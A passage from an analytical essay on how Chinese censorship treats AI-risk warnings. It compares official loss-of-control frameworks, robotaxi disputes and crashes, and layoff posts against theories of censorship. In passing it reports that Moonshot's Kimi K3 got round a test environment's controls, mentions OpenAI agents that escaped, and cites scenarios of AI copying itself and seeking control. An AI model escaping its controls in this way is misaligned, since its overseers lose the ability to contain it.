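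| Date | Western essay | Official Chinese warning |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | "Situational Awareness" | |
| September 2024 | | AI safety framework, issued under the CAC's guidance |
| March 2025 | "Superintelligence Strategy" | |
| April 2025 | "AI 2027" | |
| September 2025 | | Expanded version of the framework |
| January 2026 | "The Adolescence of Technology" | |
| July 2026 | | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference |
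| September 2026 | | Essay by the Minister of State Security |

According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the 2024 framework was the first in which China explicitly included a scenario of future loss of control. Its drafters did not rule out that an AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In the 2025 version, they added the scenario of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that this principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. In July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

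By the time Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", anyone who retold its warnings about control was close to the regulator's position. The explanation works fairly well for "AI 2027" too, since it came out seven months after the first framework. It works badly for "Situational Awareness", which came out three months before the first of these documents. Some of the 13 Chinese sources on it date from about a year later, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was doing well, but an earlier wave followed the original publication. The Zhihu users in Mao's study were worrying about humanity's future before ChatGPT existed. Official approval can't have been necessary for these posts to stay up.

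Repeating the official line doesn't guarantee that a post stays up. Censors have removed pro-government posts about protests, and around the 2017 Party congress WeChat blocked even neutral references to Party policy. During a scandal about AI, censors would probably remove posts that repeat the official line on AI along with the others.

The essays may also have influenced officials. Duff cites research by Matt Sheehan on how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers absorb foreign debates about AI and carry them into regulation. If that happened here, officials began to speak of losing control of AI partly because people had been free to read and discuss the essays, so the official warnings could not explain how that tolerance began.

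Official language probably makes abstract warnings safer to post than they were in 2024, especially when a nervous reviewer has three seconds to decide. This protection is limited because officials and Western authors worry about different things. Security minister Chen Yixin warned in a CAC magazine that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. His essay appeared on 12 September according to Zhang, or 13 September according to The Straits Times. Zhang reads it as putting the regime's political security above everything else. China Media Project has cautioned that Western readers may miss this sense of *anquan*.

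An author who writes that "an AI" may escape control, or that an American one already has, fits into this official account. It is less clear what happens to an author who says the same about a Chinese model. An incident in August 2026 could help show this. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The collective action theory predicts that Chinese posts about the incident stayed up, because nobody gathered over it. If instead official warnings protect authors, those posts should have fared worse than posts about OpenAI's escaped agents a month earlier. Comparing the two sets of posts would be easy if somebody copied them before any were deleted.

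## Jobs, driverless taxis and organised campaigns as hard cases

The Western essays warned about machines that nobody has built yet, but driverless taxis already run in more than a dozen Chinese cities. The people who fear losing work to them know which company owns the cars and which officials allowed them on the road. Their posts are grievance warnings, which are at risk of censorship under the collective action theory but should survive under the state-critique theory if they blame only the company.

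### Crashes that censors hid

The clearest report of deletion concerns a car crash. On 26 April 2024 an Aito M7 Plus, an electric car using assisted driving, hit a road maintenance vehicle on a highway in Shanxi province. A woman who said the crash had killed her husband, brother and son posted videos pleading for an investigation. According to The Star's *How safe are driverless cars in China?* (2024), all her posts soon disappeared, and she said she would not discuss the matter further. A long investigation by a Chinese business news outlet, which questioned the safety of assisted driving, also disappeared. National state media ignored the crash for nine days, then published a statement in which Aito denied responsibility. The company said its automatic brakes were designed for speeds up to 85 km/h and the car had been travelling at 114 km/h.

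Neither main theory explains this well. Nobody reported a gathering, and the woman's plea was hardly an attack on the state. A defender of the collective action theory could say that strangers might have rallied around her, but that argument would apply to almost any sympathetic victim.

The New York Times' *China is testing more driverless cars than any other country* (2024) says censors had another motive and were limiting discussion of crashes to restrain public fear of a new technology that the government was helping to develop. Pressure from the carmaker could have led to the same deletions. The Star's article was also a New York Times report from the same month, so the two accounts are not independent.

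Eleven months later a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a highway in Anhui province, killing three university students. Censors had suppressed news of earlier accidents involving assisted driving, but this time the news spread quickly and widely, according to The Star's *China delays plans for mass production of self-driving cars after accident* (2025). The Ministry of Public Security warned motorists not to sleep or play with their phones while using assisted driving. In July state television showed tests in which just under half of 36 car models safely avoided a crash near a construction site at night. By December regulators had approved only two of nine carmakers' plans to sell self-driving cars, and only for limited trials.

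The Anhui and Shanxi crashes hardly differ in the factors that the main theories use to predict censorship. Perhaps the news from Anhui spread too fast to stop, or perhaps officials had already begun to worry about the technology and found the public's alarm useful. The contrast suggests that censors do not simply allow or forbid all discussion of driverless cars.

### The July 2024 storm over Baidu's taxis

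On 7 July 2024 a driverless taxi from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, hit a pedestrian in Wuhan, and video clips were trending within hours. Baidu called the collision mild and said the pedestrian had been jaywalking, but the argument soon turned to jobs, according to Sixth Tone's *Baidu's Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China*. By 10 July Apollo Go was one of Weibo's ten top trending hashtags, NBC New York reported.

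Wuhan's drivers had reason to complain about Baidu's robotaxis. A 10-kilometre trip cost 18 to 30 yuan with an ordinary ride-hailing driver and as little as 4 to 16 yuan with Baidu. Local authorities said human drivers averaged 13.2 orders a day, while a robotaxi could complete up to 20.

Many critical comments stayed online long enough for researchers to copy them. In *The effect of technological innovation on taxi-driver profession*, Sun, Jing and colleagues analysed 22,835 comments from Weibo, TikTok and Xiaohongshu, of which 6,228 were directly about taxi drivers. Opinion on the drivers' job security was mostly negative, and people wrote about falling orders, family livelihoods and unemployment. The sample can't show how many comments censors had already removed. But the study appeared in a Chinese-language transport journal that December and presented its findings as help for policymakers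 who wanted to preserve "social harmony". The researchers evidently thought the drivers' grievance was safe to discuss in print.

Some people complained directly to officials. By 10 July Wuhan's official message board held 324 messages about the taxis, according to a Chinese news item reposted by Moomoo, a share-trading service. Users described cars that sat still at green lights or drove into the middle of a junction on red. The management committee of one of the city's development zones replied that the vehicles were still being tested and that traffic police would raise the problems with the company. The government had asked for this criticism, so Gueorguiev and Malesky would expect it to stay up.

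Other complaints came closer to organising. A Wuhan taxi company signed a statement calling for tighter limits on where the driverless cars could operate and saying technology "makes the lower class hungry", according to Fortune's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024). South China Morning Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers as service gains popularity* reported that taxi drivers also petitioned the city's transport authority to restrict the service. A post asking other drivers to sign the petition would count as a call to act, but nobody appears to have recorded what happened to such posts.

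The city's transport bureau answered the criticism by telling domestic media that the taxi trade was "relatively stable" and that Apollo Go had 400 cars in the city, not the 1,000 that many people online had claimed. Officials could have treated the higher number as false information that disrupts social order. There appears to be no record that they did, or that censors deleted posts about drivers' jobs that week.

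### Whether removal began with a gathering

The Wuhan dispute would be a good test of the collective action theory if drivers went from complaining online to gathering in the street, and they may have. *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, says Wuhan residents "protested" in 2024 because they feared taxi drivers would lose their jobs.

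That one sentence gives no date, place or number of people. The press reports from July and August 2024 describe angry posts, a company's statement and a petition, and Bloomberg may have meant only these. If a crowd did gather, the collective action theory predicts that posts about it soon disappeared, but nobody has published the evidence needed to check.

Drivers do gather elsewhere. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2024), a record of protests kept by an American advocacy group, analysed 91 protests led by taxi, ride-hailing, delivery, bus and truck drivers. Policies affecting transport workers had set off many of them. A cautious censor could treat all drivers as people who have organised before and remove their complaints before anyone gathered. The comments Sun and colleagues collected suggest that censors in 2024 did not do this, or at least not thoroughly.

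Researchers could compare removal rates before and after each of those 91 protests, but only if someone had archived the drivers' posts at the time.

The government's response is better documented than the censors'. In late 2024 regulators stopped approving new robotaxis for several months to calm public sentiment, according to Bloomberg. This resembles the Megvii case, in which officials also moved toward what online critics wanted. But a government can change a policy and still delete the complaints about it, so the freeze shows that officials knew people were angry but doesn't show whether the angry posts survived.

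Regulators again stopped issuing permits in April 2026, after more than 100 Apollo Go taxis stalled on Wuhan's streets on 31 March. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A passenger named Lu described being stuck for nearly two hours on a ring road while large trucks sped past on both sides. "I was terrified," he told a Chinese outlet cited in City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. He also said the car's emergency call system was useless.

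The table compares the four episodes. "No record" means that there are no known reports of deletions, though posts may still have been deleted.

| Episode | What stayed up | What was removed | Gathering | Theory it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aito crash, April 2024 | Aito's denial of responsibility | The bereaved woman's posts and a news investigation | None reported | Neither; protection of an industry or a company fits better |
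| Apollo Go dispute, July 2024 | Videos, and many comments about jobs | No record | A petition, and possibly a protest | State critique, slightly, if people did gather |
| Xiaomi crash, March 2025 | News of the crash and public debate | No record | None reported | Neither; both predict survival |
| Apollo Go failure, March 2026 | News reports and a passenger's complaint | No record | None reported | Neither; both predict survival |

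The Aito crash is the most awkward case for using the collective action theory to predict what will happen to warnings about AI. Censors removed specific, sympathetic posts about the danger of an automated system, apparently without waiting for a crowd to form. Strong evidence still supports the theory for protests, but the theory can't fully predict how censors will treat posts about products that the government wants to succeed.

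### Posts about AI layoffs

Ride-hailing has absorbed many people who lost other work. Liu Yi, a 36-year-old in Wuhan, started driving part-time when construction slowed, and was soon watching his neighbours order driverless taxis. "Everyone will go hungry," he told Reuters, in a story the Inquirer republished as *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace*. He said this to a reporter, so it doesn't show what he could have posted online.

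There is even less evidence about other occupations, and nobody appears to have counted how many posts about AI layoffs Chinese censors removed in 2025 and 2026. Liu Shengyu's essay about AI taking over his own work at DeepSeek stayed up, but he hadn't lost his job and didn't blame any Chinese employer. Bloomberg's 2026 report describes Beijing as balancing "negative public sentiment over AI-related job losses" against its wish to develop the technology. Officials could have learned of that sentiment through petitions and internal reports as easily as through public posts.

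Posts about layoffs would appear at a tense time. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2025) counted 5,343 protests and other acts of dissent during 2025, 44 per cent more than in 2024. Workers led about eight events a day in the last three months of the year, or 54 per cent of the 1,363 recorded in that period. These covered labour disputes of every kind, so they aren't evidence that AI caused unrest. But they give a censor who fears gatherings reason to be nervous when a whole workforce complains at once.

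Suppose a woman writes that her company has replaced her with software. She might be one of thousands of strangers with similar stories. If she adds that the company dismissed all 200 people on her floor last Friday, she is describing a group who could meet as easily as the forty pensioners in one building. The collective action theory therefore predicts a much greater risk of censorship for the longer story.

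A deletion would still be hard to interpret, because censors could remove either story for reasons unconnected with a gathering. The CAC has campaigned against gloomy posts, and the government dislikes bad economic news. Chan writes that Chinese policymakers don't want AI to set off social instability or a mass movement strong enough to topple the Party. That fear is about AI's effects on society, but policymakers who hold it would probably also worry about posts describing the damage.

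### Calls to slow or halt AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Under the collective action theory, a Chinese post endorsing the statement should survive because it doesn't call for protest. Under the state-critique theory, its survival should depend on which laboratories it asks to stop. A demand addressed to American laboratories would suit the government, but one addressed to Chinese laboratories would oppose national policy.

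No study appears to have tracked how Chinese platforms treated posts about the statement, so their treatment can't yet be used as evidence for or against either theory. The most informative case would be a well-known scientist in China who signed the statement and then defended the signature on Weibo or WeChat. Such a post would be uninvited, would come from an influential person and would not call for a gathering. If it stayed up and publicly visible, the theories that emphasise criticism or influential speakers would both lose some support. An anonymous translation of the statement would be much less informative.

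In September 2026, state media repeated Amodei's call for a slowdown in order to rebut it, so the idea was not forbidden. But a Chinese reader who publicly agreed with him would have been siding with an American executive whom those articles accused of trying to hold China back. Few people would do that even without censorship.

The Wuhan dispute involved a more ordinary call to slow AI. The taxi company and the drivers asked local officials to restrict a technology that national leaders were promoting, and regulators later paused approvals of new vehicles. The company and drivers made a local request about people's livelihoods and looked to the government to fix the problem. Someone who asked the central government to abandon its race for more powerful AI would have none of those advantages.

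### Money, law and the scarcity of independent groups

Organised campaigns need money as well as posts that survive censorship. In October 2026 ChinaTalk concluded that a lack of money was the main reason China has so few independent organisations working on AI safety. A graduate who worries about the risks of AI can choose between an underfunded doctorate and a handful of jobs, so for most people the subject remains a hobby. The article estimates that Western donors give 250 to 600 million dollars a year to AI safety, while independent work in China gets almost nothing.

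China has less charitable money of every kind. Its charities received about 21 billion dollars in 2023, compared with 557 billion in the United States. If Chinese donors cared about AI safety exactly as much as Western ones do, the amount they gave would be roughly:

**expected Chinese giving = Western giving to AI safety × (Chinese donations ÷ American donations)**

That comes to between 9 and 23 million dollars a year. The estimate is rough because it compares Western spending on AI safety with American donations alone and mixes different years. Still, it suggests that the smaller size of Chinese philanthropy explains much of the gap with the West, but not why so little reaches independent groups in China, since several million dollars could pay for a few small organisations.

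Donors' habits explain some of the rest. Companies gave 77 per cent of Chinese donations in 2023 and individuals 22 per cent, whereas in the United States individuals gave 67 per cent. More than 60 per cent of the Chinese money went to health and education. A company that needs the goodwill of officials has little reason to fund a group whose conclusions might embarrass a ministry. Scandals such as the 2011 Guo Meimei affair have also made the public suspicious of charities.

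The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and Article 4 places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. A registered charity could probably study how to keep AI under control, because the Party says it wants that too, but it could hardly campaign against the Party's AI strategy.

Foreign money doesn't offer an easy way round this. Under the Overseas NGO Law, also passed in 2016, a foreign non-profit must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the police oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese non-profits used to get 80 to 90 per cent of their funding from abroad and now get that share from domestic sources. ChinaTalk considers Beijing unlikely to allow large foreign donations to Chinese AI safety groups, even if it fully accepted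 the case for their work.

Most work on AI safety therefore happens inside state-backed institutions that have other duties. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has a safety programme and produces about one in ten of the papers in a database of Chinese research on advanced AI risks, but it also builds its own models. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people already employed elsewhere.

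A shortage of money and restrictions on foreign funding explain the lack of research groups much better than censorship does. Censorship has not stopped Chinese scientists from publishing on AI safety, officials from speaking of losing control of AI, or articles about the danger from reaching large audiences.

Volunteers can start a campaigning group with a chat group and a petition. If money were the main obstacle, cheap amateur campaigns to halt AI should be easier to find than expensive research institutes. ChinaTalk's article is mostly about paid careers and can't show whether anyone has tried to start one. The risk of punishment, the rules on organisations and the removal of calls to act could all deter people, though some may not be worried enough to join.

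Separating law from censorship is also artificial here. ChinaTalk describes a government that wants charities to deliver services it approves of without becoming an independent source of political organisation. King and colleagues argued that censors remove posts about protests because China's leaders fear much the same thing. So if researchers found that censors had removed hardly any posts from groups campaigning against AI, the reason could be that such groups had never formed.

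### Hu Jiaqi's campaign

Hu Jiaqi is a Chinese writer who argues that technology will drive humanity extinct. He says he took up the subject in 1979 and that his book *Saving Humanity* was banned in China. If the book was banned, it looks like a counterexample to the claim that abstract warnings survive censorship, because a warning about human extinction is highly abstract.

Nobody independent of Hu appears to have confirmed the ban. The evidence that the book came out openly is better. Wikipedia's article *Saving Humanity* cites a 6 August 2007 announcement of the book's publication from China Book International, a state-backed programme that promotes Chinese books abroad, and a *Beijing Evening News* report from that July on a publishing fair. Officials could have banned the book afterwards, but its subject had not kept it from being published and advertised.

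Hu's campaigning is a more likely reason for any ban than his book's theme. He has campaigned since July 2007, according to *Anthropologist Hu Jiaqi has published Saving Humanity in the United States* (2019), a post on a blog in his name, in which he promises to keep calling for change until he dies. Under both the collective action theory and Gallagher and Miller's account of influential outsiders, censors have more reason to worry about a man seeking supporters than about a gloomy book. But the book appeared and the campaign began at almost the same time, so the dates can't show which one prompted any ban.

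Hu's argument also goes beyond technology. He says human society has made "comprehensive mistakes" in its direction and mode of development, and officials who justify their rule by economic and scientific progress could read that as a challenge. Later warnings of human extinction, including Yu's column on Sina Finance, have fared better. Yu is not known to have founded a movement, but Yu also wrote 19 years after Hu, when the President himself was talking about losing control of AI. Comparing the two writers therefore can't show which difference mattered. The order banning Hu's book, if one exists, might state the reason for the ban.
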